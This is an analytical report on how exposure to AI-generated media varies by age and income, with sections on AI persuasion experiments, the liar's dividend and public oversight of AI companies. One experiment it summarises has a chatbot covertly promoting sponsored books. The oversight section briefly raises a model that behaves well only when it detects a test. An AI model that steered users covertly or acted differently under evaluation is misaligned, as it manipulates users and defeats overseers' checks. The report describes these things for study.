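The hardest obstacle is probably commercial. Hutchinson describes companies encouraging AI use even as they try to limit its results. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement drops sharply once people know AI made something. Platforms that depend on engagement therefore have a reason to keep their labels small. PPC Land reports that Meta, which signed the EU code, has warned that too many labels could end up "overwhelming people". That could be true, but the argument also serves Meta's interests.

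But commercial interest can favour filtering too. Deezer earns much of its money from subscribers, who can cancel, and most of the plays its AI tracks received were fraudulent. Snapchat depends on advertising but still stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos, presumably because it judged that users disliked them. Hutchinson thinks platforms overestimated how much audiences wanted AI and expects one of them to ban AI-generated content altogether. However, if platforms are responding to users' dislike, the pressure will come from users who notice synthetic media, and a platform whose users mostly mistake it for real media will face much less pressure.

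## Age groups and whether their habits will last

In Kim and Kim's figures, people in their sixties are the least likely to notice a synthetic face. There is evidence that the kind of AI-generated media people see differs by age, but nobody has shown that the amount does. Popular accounts that treat older people as the group that sees the most synthetic media therefore go beyond the evidence.

### Young adults choose AI more

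Two surveys from 2026 show a large gap in chosen exposure. Gottfried and colleagues conducted one in February, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the other, a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July.

| Age | Ever use a chatbot (Pew) | Have heard a lot about chatbots (Pew) | Did not use or interact with AI in the past month (Annenberg) |
|---|---|---|---|
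| 18–29 | 66% | 66% | 15% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 52% | 16% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 35% | 21% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 20% | 34% |

In the oldest group, 77% never use a chatbot but only 34% had no contact with AI in a month. These figures differ because the two surveys asked different questions. Annenberg asked about using or interacting with AI, which can include a search summary or a voice assistant. If everyone who uses a chatbot also counted as having had contact with AI, roughly four in ten Americans over 65 come across AI without using a chatbot. Older people therefore seem to encounter most of the AI they know about without seeking it out.

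Young adults do not lead on every measure. In Annenberg's summer survey, 23% of people aged 30 to 49 used AI almost every day, compared with 14% of those under 30. In the spring, the figures were 28% for the older group and 25% for the younger. The drop among young adults could be partly because students had no coursework in July, but only about 210 people under 30 answered each survey, so chance may also have contributed.

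News habits differ by age in a similar way. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 data, 52% of people aged 18 to 24 named social media, video networks or chatbots as their main source of news, compared with 20% of those over 55. About 15% of the younger group had used AI to get news in the past week, according to the University of Oxford's *Young audiences are redefining how they consume news, new Reuters report argues*, which draws on surveys up to 2025. That was about twice the rate among all adults that year. Teenagers may use these sources even more. Fortune (2026) reports that 57% of Americans aged 13 to 17 get news from social media at least once a day, and about two in ten get it daily from chatbots.

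Only the chatbot figures definitely measure exposure to AI output. A 20-year-old who gets her news from a TikTok presenter is mostly watching a person talk, but AI-generated video is common in her feed, so she could also be seeing a lot of it.

### Whether older Facebook users are saturated

*Boomers on Facebook Are Leaving Comments* (Tangermann, 2026) describes AI-generated young women on Facebook whose videos attract admiring replies from older men. One of them, a fictional mechanic, drew almost 1,000 comments. Tangermann judged the commenters' ages from their profiles, and he was looking for people who had been fooled. His examples show that some older men believe these videos are real, but not how common this is or whether younger men do the same on other platforms.

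Facebook's audience is also less elderly than the stereotype suggests. In Verasight's 2025 survey, 77% of Americans aged 65 and over used it, as did 70% of those aged 50 to 64, 74% of those aged 30 to 49 and 55% of those under 30. If Facebook's users are saturated with synthetic media, so are most Americans aged 30 and over. Young people get their news mainly through TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, and Kapwing's new TikTok account received far more synthetic video than its new YouTube account.

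Better evidence comes from Miskolczi's *The illusion of reality*, which examined AI-generated images on 12 Facebook pages and 8,922 user reactions to them. Old couples celebrating an anniversary were the most common subject (14% of images). Scenes of a lost rural life made up 11.5%, and another 10% invited pity for people who were old or poor, with captions such as "Would you like to sit down with them for a coffee?" Birthday wishes were the most common type of comment (22%). Only 269 comments, or 3%, pointed out that an image was AI-generated.

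These pictures seem designed for older viewers. But Miskolczi did not report the commenters' ages, and some of the comments came from bots. He searched for birthday posts and then chose pages for variety, so the mix of subjects does not represent Facebook as a whole. The 3% is also a poor measure of how many people recognised the images as fake, since most people who spot a fake probably scroll on without saying so.

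Sellers match synthetic people to their customers. A July 2026 story in 404 Media's *AI Slop* coverage describes how Rosabella, a supplement company, marketed its products on TikTok with AI content. The story quotes advice to "make your avatar 50 years old" when selling health products to a 50-year-old. The same method works for a 20-year-old, and cheap production makes it possible to target both.

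### Why older people shared more false news

A study that predates generative AI did much to establish the belief that older people are especially vulnerable online. *Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019) linked survey answers to Facebook posts from the 2016 American presidential campaign, for respondents who agreed to share them. Users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites as the youngest group did, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for education, ideology and party. But more than nine in ten users overall shared no such articles, and only a minority of older users did.

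Researchers have offered three main explanations for why older people share more false stories. The first is skill, since people who came late to the internet may struggle to tell a news site from an imitation or a real photograph from an edited one. The second is that older people, who have fewer casual acquaintances, may care more about connecting with others than about accuracy when they share something. Brashier and Schacter (2020) argue for this in *Aging in an Era of Fake News*, where they also argue that declining mental ability cannot explain the pattern alone. The third is exposure on the platform, since someone whose friends and favourite pages post many false stories has more chances to pass one on, however well they judge each story.

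Later work weakens the skill explanation for written news. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan et al., 2024) pooled 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged whether headlines were true. Older participants judged more accurately than younger ones and were more inclined to call a headline false. A lifetime of following public affairs probably helps. However, people who take part in online experiments may be more practised internet users than others their age, which would inflate the older group's results in particular.

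Knowing about politics does little to help people judge whether a picture of a stranger's face is real. *When fakes feel real*, a brain-imaging study of younger and older adults, found that people judged deepfake images to be more real than genuine ones, and that this tendency was stronger in older adults. The mistake was associated with lower activity in a brain region called the anterior insula in both age groups, so the imaging did not reveal a separate cause in older people. A 70-year-old who is good at rejecting false headlines could therefore still be bad at rejecting synthetic photographs.

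Confidence may make this worse. In *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, older viewers of health videos were sure they could recognise AI presenters but had no consistent method. One said they could tell "with just one look". Some based their confidence on AI videos they had already seen, including ones with talking animals. Such videos are easy to identify, and people don't know which fakes they missed, so seeing obvious fakes can make them overconfident.

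Older people also check less. *Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026) describes a CNET survey in which 25% of American social media users did nothing to check whether an image or video was real, compared with 36% among baby boomers. Most boomers did check in some way, most often by looking for visual flaws, which become rarer as AI generators improve.

Sociability could explain some of the comments Miskolczi collected. About 8% were attempts to start a conversation, such as "Good evening to you all." Someone who writes this under an AI-generated picture may have been deceived by it, or may not care where it came from. A person who doesn't care loses very little, unless the replies are also machine-generated.

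### Cohort effects and life-stage effects

A cohort effect is a habit that a generation keeps as it ages. A life-stage effect is a habit that changes as people grow older, for example when they finish studying, have children or retire. A period effect is a change that affects everyone at the same time, such as the arrival of ChatGPT.

One survey cannot tell these apart. Suppose, to simplify the Reuters Institute's figures, that 52% of 20-year-olds and 20% of 60-year-olds get their news mainly from social media, video or chatbots, with a straight line between them. The share then falls by 0.8 percentage points for each year of age. Each explanation gives a prediction for 2036:

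| Explanation | Today's 20-year-olds, then aged 30 | People who are 20 in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Life stage only | 44% | 52% |
| Cohort only | 52% | 60% |
| Life stage, plus a rise of 0.8 points a year for everyone | 52% | 60% |

The last two rows are identical. Age is the current year minus the year of birth, so some combination of life-stage and period effects can produce exactly the same pattern as a steady cohort effect. To tell them apart, researchers need other information, such as why people acquired the habit.

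Young people's main sources of news changed between 2015 and 2025, according to Reporterzy.info's summary of Reuters Institute research. Social media rose from 21% to 39%, while newspaper websites fell from 36% to 24% and television fell from 28% to 21%. The age group is the same at both dates, so the change cannot be explained only by habits that young people have always had and grow out of.

Young people's reliance on television news depends partly on where they live. *Generational Gaps*, from an early edition of the Digital News Report survey, found that television was the main news source for 12% of 18- to 24-year-olds in Britain and 41% in Japan. Among people over 65, the figures were 56% and 65%. If youth alone turned people away from television news, the two countries should have looked more alike.

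The strongest sign of a cohort effect is in newspaper reading. The Reuters Institute found that, among 18–24s who had not read a newspaper that week, 56% had never read one regularly. These people have no newspaper habit to return to when they settle down. They could still start one, as some earlier generations did when they bought a home or started a family. But those generations had few other ways to find out about the local council, while 30-year-olds in 2036 will have chatbots on their phones.

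Facebook use may be another habit that lasts. Nieman Lab reported in 2022 that people then in their late twenties and early thirties remained loyal to Facebook, the network they had largely grown up with, while those under 25 had moved away or never joined. Three years later, Verasight found Facebook use lowest among the under-30s, who by then included everyone in that younger group. Three years is a short period to judge by, though, and the older group may be staying partly because their friends are still there.

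Chatbot use, by contrast, has risen at every age, and people in their thirties and forties have caught up with those in their twenties, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Those who caught up belong to older generations, so this is mainly a period effect. The young adopted chatbots early, and their lead could shrink a good deal even without younger generations replacing older ones.

The gap with pensioners will probably close more slowly. About seven in ten American adults who don't use chatbots say they are unlikely to start within a year, and they most often cite lack of interest as a major reason. Most of the change may instead come from people who already use chatbots when they turn 65. By 2041, today's 50–64s will be 65 to 79. If they keep their current habits, 42% of that age group will use chatbots, nearly double the 23% of over-65s who do so now. Retirement could lower that share,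 because some of them use chatbots only for work.

### Age and class together

Age could matter more than class, so that rich and poor 20-year-olds have more in common with each other than with their grandparents. Or age could add to the effect of class, leaving older people with little money furthest behind. Telling which is true requires results broken down by age combined with income or education, but the main surveys of chatbot and platform use publish the age results separately.

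If the effects of age and income simply add up, they give a rough estimate of chatbot use for each combination of the two. In Pew's data, 49% of adults use chatbots. Use is 17 points above that average among people aged 18 to 29 and 26 points below it among over-65s. It is 17 points above average among upper-income people and 8 points below among lower-income people. The same method works for Facebook use with Verasight's figures, using incomes under $50,000 and over $150,000.

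| Group | Estimated chatbot use | Estimated Facebook use |
|---|---|---|
| Young, higher income | 83% | 47% |
| Young, lower income | 58% | 58% |
| Older, higher income | 40% | 69% |
| Older, lower income | 15% | 80% |

On these estimates, a young person with little money is more likely to use a chatbot than an affluent pensioner, so age matters more than income. But the effects of age and income also compound. Older, poorer people choose to see the least AI-generated media but use Facebook the most. If Miskolczi's images are typical of what AI pages post there, much of the synthetic media this group sees consists of sentimental pictures that they are badly placed to recognise as AI-generated.

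The true figures could be further apart or closer together. Affluent pensioners may have used chatbots in professional jobs before they retired, which would widen the income gap among older people. Income is also a poor guide to class among young adults and pensioners. A medical student and a retired cleaner may fall in the same lower-income band, although the student probably uses a chatbot every day and the cleaner may never have heard of one. Surveys that report only income group such people together and may understate the class gap among people of the same age. In countries where far fewer older people went to university, surveys that report only education may overstate the class gap, because part of any difference between graduates and others reflects age.

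How long a divide lasts depends on its cause. If habits change only with life stage, two people of different ages who see very different amounts of AI-generated media in 2026 may see equal amounts over their lives. A divide between cohorts lasts longer but disappears as generations replace one another. A class divide can last longer than either if children from poorer homes grow up with a feed as their only source of news and keep that habit, while children from richer homes grow up with both the same feed and a newspaper.

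## What heavy exposure does to knowledge and trust

A gap in exposure that lasted for generations would matter most if it left some people knowing less than others. Synthetic media could reduce what people know by convincing them of falsehoods, making them doubt true things, or taking up time they would have spent on better information. These effects may fall on different people, so unequal exposure could produce a wide gap in one kind of knowledge and none in another.

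### Whether a few people see most of it

Before generative AI, a very small minority accounted for most exposure to false news online. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and estimated what their owners saw during the 2016 presidential campaign. One percent of these people accounted for 80% of all exposure to fake news sources. This group tended to be older, conservative and very interested in politics. Ceren Budak and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider research and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, while a fringe who want such content see a lot. On this evidence, most people, rich or poor, had little false news to avoid.

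Synthetic media as a whole can't be that concentrated, because there is too much of it. Suppose it makes up 18% of everything people view in their feeds. This is only a rough guide, because GPTZero's 18% is a share of distinct posts. If 1% of people saw 80% of all synthetic media, they would account for at least 14.4% of all viewing. If the average person spent an hour and a half a day in feeds, these people would have to average more than 21 hours a day.

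Most synthetic posts, however, make no false claim about public affairs. Far fewer are deceptive, and a fringe audience could see most of those. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, for example, describes a 2026 collection of British cases in which AI copies of Sir Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced fees for using toilets and taxes on Christmas decorations. The clips followed a template and seemed to target people who already distrusted the government. The researchers could not measure whether the clips changed anyone's attitudes.

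Recommendation systems could weaken the concentration that Grinberg and colleagues found. Twitter users in 2016 mostly saw posts from accounts they had chosen to follow, while a TikTok feed draws heavily on accounts the user doesn't follow. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) describes "AI influencers" whose synthetic health advice reaches millions of people, many of whom never looked for it.

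Exposure also depends on the type of algorithm. In the simulations in *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (2025), ranking by popularity spread false items widely once they caught on. Matching users with similar users created clusters of naive people among whom false items spread easily, while recommending items similar to ones a user already liked reduced exposure to false items. The researchers assumed that false items were more engaging than ordinary news, so the simulations can't show how common these patterns are on real platforms. Nobody appears to have repeated Grinberg and colleagues' count for synthetic media. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied how users judge what they see and paid little attention to how it reached them.

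### How far AI can change people's minds

Seeing a false claim does harm only if people believe it or act on it. The largest experiments on AI persuasion involve chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A 200-word message by the same model, which is a better guide to what a post in a feed might do, moved them about 7 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

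The models persuaded people best when the researchers told them to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a company that trained a chatbot to persuade could also expose its users to more false claims.

AI can also move people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased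 signing mainly among existing supporters. AI-generated clips aimed at people who already distrust a government could therefore get them to act even without changing anyone's mind.

All these participants were paid to take part, and most people don't spend nine minutes debating policy with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

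| What participants experienced | Shift in attitudes | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 s.d. | 1 percentage point (could be chance) |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 s.d. | 21 percentage points |

The average effect of a message is the share of people it reaches multiplied by its effect on those people. The hidden campaign raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points, so its average effect of 0.034 standard deviations implies an effect of about 0.07 (0.034 ÷ 0.51) on the people it reached. Limited reach therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold difference between the two treatments. The other factor of about five comes from the message itself, which was usually a passing remark. The sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a hidden-persuasion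 conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

Repetition did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded. This is one of the few direct tests of whether heavier exposure to AI persuasion has a larger effect, but it covers only light exposure, since even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations.

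Items in a feed are more like these passing remarks than like a long argument, so seeing many of them may not change a person's mind much. AI is most persuasive in conversation, and affluent and educated people use chatbots more, but few of them discuss elections with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

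Shopping may be different, because people ask chatbots what to buy. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles, picked at random, were sponsored. With a search engine that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2% did. A warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and very few could identify the promoted titles. If companies put sponsored recommendations only in free versions of their chatbots, people who don't pay would be steered more, even if they used chatbots less.

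### Pictures, text and knowing that something is fake

Fabricated text may mislead people more than fabricated images. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, summarise a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants. They report that people have become harder to fool with AI images, while false text from newer language models often seems more credible than the truth. Most of the trials took place in the United States and Western Europe.

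Education and professional experience do not reliably protect people from being fooled by AI-generated pictures and videos either. In March 2026, Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared an AI-generated video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv. beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims* describes an August 2025 survey in which 35% of Americans believed AI-generated pictures and videos of Donald Trump were authentic, and another 38% were unsure. The survey showed the images to every respondent, so it measures how many people might be fooled if they saw them, not how many had been.

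Recognising a fake doesn't fully protect a viewer. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched a deepfake in which someone appeared to admit guilt. The video influenced their judgment of the person's guilt even when they had been warned that this particular video was fake and said they believed the warning. Deepfakes of politicians had a similar effect in an experiment reported by PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. Fact-checks made people more doubtful of the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations, though most of the damage faded within a week.

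These results support filters over labels, because people still watch a labelled video. They also suggest that a graduate who recognises most fakes but sees many of them is less protected than her accuracy implies.

### Doubting what is true

People who have learned to expect fakes may reject real material. ZINE's *A Report on AI Content Detection & Reality* describes a YouGov survey, commissioned by ZINE, that asked Americans what they do when they can't tell whether AI made something. 12% said they assume it is fake, and 2% assume it is real. Another 52% said they look for confirmation, though ZINE thinks that figure is far too high to be true. The 23% who ignore the item and move on miss the information if it is real, as do the 12% who assume it is fake, and together these groups make up 35% of respondents.

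Uncertainty varies with age and politics. Among baby boomers, 41% said they came across such items every day, compared with 20% of Generation Z, although the gap partly reflects how readily people in each group become suspicious or admit it. Among liberals, 63% said they check, compared with 42% of conservatives. ZINE reports no results by income or education, so the survey can't show whether doubt varies with either.

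Warnings about AI can spread doubt without improving judgment. In *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025), some of the 897 Canadian participants watched short videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Those who watched a video were more likely to call news false, but no better at telling true news from false. A hypothetical reader judging ten true and ten false stories might reject seven false and three true stories before a warning, and eight false and four true stories after it. She would judge 14 of the 20 correctly both times, but would wrongly reject one more true story after the warning.

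*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports another pair of experiments, in which a warning made people trust AI-generated information less in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the misleading article they then read. Valenzuela and Herasimenka are more optimistic, reporting that brief explanations and reminders lower the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. But reducing belief in false stories helps only if people still believe true ones, and Tulin and colleagues' result shows that they may not.

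Labels on individual items seem to cause less general doubt. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made people rate the labeled content as less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. Suspicion can still weaken a message that is broadly right. In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, realistic disaster pictures made people more afraid and sad but also made them feel manipulated, especially when they suspected the pictures were AI-generated.

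### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage dishonest people gain when everyone knows convincing fakes exist. Someone caught on a genuine recording can say that AI made it. During protests in Iran, government supporters claimed that a video of a man sitting in the road in front of armed police was AI-generated, according to Metodo Viral's *AI fueled disinformation Netanyahu proves he's alive*. The New York Times had confirmed that the video was authentic.

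The size of the dividend depends on how common fakes are and how often guilty people lie. Let f be the share of damaging clips that are fake, and let g be the share of guilty politicians who claim that a genuine clip is fake. Suppose that innocent politicians always deny a fake. After hearing a denial, a rational viewer should think the clip is genuine with probability

(1 − f)g ÷ [(1 − f)g + f].

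Suppose every politician shown in a fake damaging clip denies that it is real, and half of those shown in real clips do the same. If 2% of damaging clips are fake, a denial lowers a viewer's belief that the clip is real by 2 points, from 98% to 96%. If 20% are fake, it lowers that belief by 13 points, from 80% to 67%. If every guilty politician lied, a denial would not change the viewer's belief, but that belief would still start at 80% instead of 98%.

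Experiments disagree about whether politicians can benefit from falsely calling a real scandal misinformation when there is video of it. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, told more than 15,000 American adults about real political scandals, then showed some of them a reply in which the politician called the story misinformation. When people had read about the scandal, the false claim raised support for politicians more than an apology or silence did, but it was largely ineffective when they had watched a video. It did not reduce general trust in the media. The researchers suggested in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* that such claims might become more effective as people became more aware of deepfakes.

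*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) did find a dividend for video. The researchers showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim, but 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

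But an apology admits to being drunk at work, so part of this difference may be the damage done by confessing. Grohmann and colleagues' own analysis supports this reading, since the belief that someone had manipulated the video accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point advantage, about a sixth. Schiff and colleagues may have found little effect because they compared the lie about a video with no reply at all.

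Viewers with local knowledge can reject false claims that real recordings are AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines replies to a tweet that dismissed a Sudanese recording as AI-generated. Most commenters rejected the claim because the recording contained inside jokes and local jargon that they thought AI could not produce. That reasoning will become less reliable as AI improves, and foreigners without this local knowledge cannot use it.

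### Losing better information

A new form of entertainment can leave people less informed. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, cites Matthew Gentzkow's finding that the arrival of television in the United States reduced political knowledge and voter turnout. It also cites research by James Snyder and David Strömberg, who found that voters knew less about their representatives in Congress where the press covered those representatives less.

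The closest experiment on feed composition had more mixed results. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube during the 2024 election campaign. Depending on the group, the creators' videos were mostly political, mostly apolitical or almost entirely non-political. The researchers paid some participants to take quizzes about the videos every two weeks. These participants spent about 10% more time on social media, and all three groups knew more about politics by the end than people who received no encouragement, with the largest gain among those who followed political creators.

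Extra time in a feed therefore did not make these people less informed, even when they followed creators who avoided politics. They probably came across political posts anyway, as people did on Facebook before they left it. But the campaign was at its height, and their feeds in 2024 contained less synthetic media than feeds do now. Chmel and colleagues changed whom people followed, and nobody appears to have experimentally changed the share of synthetic media in people's feeds and then tested what they know.

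A rough calculation suggests that replacing human posts with synthetic ones within a feed would reduce news knowledge only slightly. Suppose a feed is 20% synthetic and people spend 3% of their time in it on news, or 1.8 minutes in an hour. If the synthetic share rises to 60% and displaces all kinds of human posts equally, news falls to 0.9 minutes. People who left Facebook lost only about a tenth of a standard deviation in news knowledge, so losing half the news in a feed should reduce knowledge by less than that over a similar period. The loss is larger if synthetic media makes feeds so absorbing that someone gives up half an hour of newspaper reading, or if the feed is their only source of news.

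### Chatbots as a source of knowledge

Chatbots could narrow the knowledge gap, because they can explain a complicated subject at any hour and at whatever level the reader needs. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), people asked to research political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as people asked to use a search engine. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that this held for all four issues in the trials, even when the chatbot was instructed to be more persuasive. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* describes two nationally representative American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

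Ash and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether chatbots help people who start out knowing less. In October 2024, they asked 1,463 California voters about measures on the state's November ballot. Half used the official 144-page voter guide, and half used BallotBot, a chatbot that answered from the guide's text. BallotBot's users were 18% more accurate on questions that required reading deep into the guide and answered them 10% faster. They did no better on basic questions, but they were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer.

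BallotBot also led people with less knowledge to expect that learning more would take less effort, but only if the researchers had told them how well they had done. A week later, when participants took a similar quiz without either tool, the two groups scored the same. About 80% of the participants were highly educated, so the results provide little evidence about people who left school early.

A tool that helps less informed people more than others can still widen the knowledge gap if a smaller share of them use it. Suppose using a chatbot for news adds ten points to a once-a-day reader's score on a political quiz and five points to a news lover's. According to the Reuters Institute, 7% of once-a-day readers and 18% of news lovers use chatbots for news each week. At those rates, the average gain would be 0.7 points for once-a-day readers and 0.9 for news lovers.

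The experiments avoid this problem by telling people what to look up. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that politics makes up only a small share of ordinary AI use, though the share was higher in countries with more constrained media and internet access, where a chatbot may provide information that is hard to get elsewhere. A chatbot could therefore matter more to a student in a country with a censored press than to a Californian with a voter guide.

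Jaidka and Furniturewala argue in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* that chatbot-guided search can also widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 46% of American adults said AI would make complicated information easier to understand, but 22% thought it would make it easier to know what information about the government is true. Only 20% said it was easy to check whether AI-generated information was accurate.

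### Effects on people who opt out

Someone who leaves TikTok for a newspaper avoids most false clips and regains the time spent watching them, so those harms fall mainly on people who keep watching. Doubt spreads more widely, because people can learn that fakes exist from a newspaper as easily as from a feed. The AI quiz in Süddeutsche Zeitung, for example, slightly reduced trust even among the newspaper's own subscribers.

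The liar's dividend could affect newspaper readers more than people who watch the clips. In Schiff and colleagues' experiments, false denials worked mainly on people who had read about a scandal rather than watched video of it. A subscriber who reads that a minister has called a recording a deepfake, but never plays it, is in much the same position.

Courts have to deal with claims that recordings are fake, however much AI-generated media their judges see. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander on trial for war crimes who says that someone cloned his voice on a recording of an unlawful order. Even if the judges don't believe him, the claim can help him because the prosecution may have to spend time and money proving that the recording is genuine.

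People who opt out are still affected by how everyone else votes. Suppose hidden persuasion reached a third of voters and raised support for one side among them by one percentage point, the estimate from Velez and colleagues' experiment. Overall support for that side would rise by a third of a point, widening its lead in a two-way vote by two-thirds of a point. That would change the result only in a very close election, and the one-point estimate could be due to chance.

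## Public oversight of advanced AI if audiences divide

Elections let voters punish a government that handles AI badly, but they come every few years and also decide many other questions. Between elections, pollsters tell politicians what people think, journalists investigate companies, and regulators invite written comments on the rules they propose. Employees sometimes reveal what their employer has kept private, and lawsuits can make a company's conduct public. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI and quoted his conversations with ChatGPT in their complaint. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month.

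### Police patrols and fire alarms

Most people cannot judge whether a company has tested a new AI model properly, so public oversight has to work without requiring them to. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes a less demanding arrangement. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for trouble by inspecting samples of a government agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and they step in when somebody complains. The paper concludes that Congress appeared to neglect the agencies it supervised because it mostly relied on fire alarms, which outsiders did not notice. Busy legislators prefer this method because patrols take up much of their time with things nobody minds.

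AI has both patrol and alarm oversight. The UK AI Security Institute provides the first by testing companies' models. Kelsey Piper raised an alarm in May 2024, when she reported in Vox that OpenAI had told departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Readers could see what was wrong without understanding language models. OpenAI released former employees from those promises the same month.

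Arthur Lupia tested how much this kind of help can do in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994). He surveyed 339 Los Angeles voters who had just voted on five competing, very complicated ballot measures on car insurance. Voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which side the insurance industry was on, voted much like those who knew a lot.

The shortcut fails when voters are wrong about who is speaking. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that websites of unknown origin posed as local newspapers in key House of Representatives races during the 2026 midterm campaign. ChatGPT drew on these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. A voter who trusts her local paper could have taken advice from a campaign without knowing it.

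An invented example shows why credibility matters more than expertise. Suppose 100 worrying stories about AI companies could circulate in a year, and ten of them are true. If officials hear 80% of the true stories and 5% of the false ones, 64% of the stories they hear are true. If cheap synthetic text and video lead them to hear 30% of the false stories, that share falls to 23%. If citizens were expert enough to report every true problem, it would rise only to 27%. If someone instead checked who was behind each story, so that officials heard only 10% of the false ones, it would rise to 47%.

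Public complaints also work only for problems that people can notice. A family can tell that a chatbot gave their son dangerous advice, but nobody outside a company can tell that its unreleased model behaves well only when it detects a test. For problems like that, the public depends on official monitoring and on insiders. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, provides a little of both by requiring large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and protecting employees who raise concerns.

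### What people know and think about AI

Alarms work better if people are paying some attention, and poorer Americans report having heard less about AI. The table gives results from the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues.

| | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 44% | 47% | 60% |
| Expect AI to harm society over 20 years | 40% | 42% | 33% |
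| Expect it to benefit society | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Not sure | 19% | 11% | 8% |

Poorer people are more pessimistic about AI and more often undecided. Among those who gave an opinion, 49% of lower-income and 36% of upper-income adults expected harm. But this difference is modest compared with what the income groups agree on. Pessimists outnumber optimists in every group, and about two-thirds of all adults think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

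Having heard a lot about AI is also a weak measure of knowledge. When Pew asked what technology first came to mind, about three in ten people mentioned chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. Someone can hear a lot about ChatGPT without learning how a company decides that a model is safe to release.

People divide by occupation much as they do by income. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* found in December 2025 that people in knowledge-based industries tended to see AI's effects as positive, while negative expectations were more common in manual and service jobs and in fields such as health care. About 58% of people in creative or knowledge work had heard a great deal about AI, compared with 42% of all adults.

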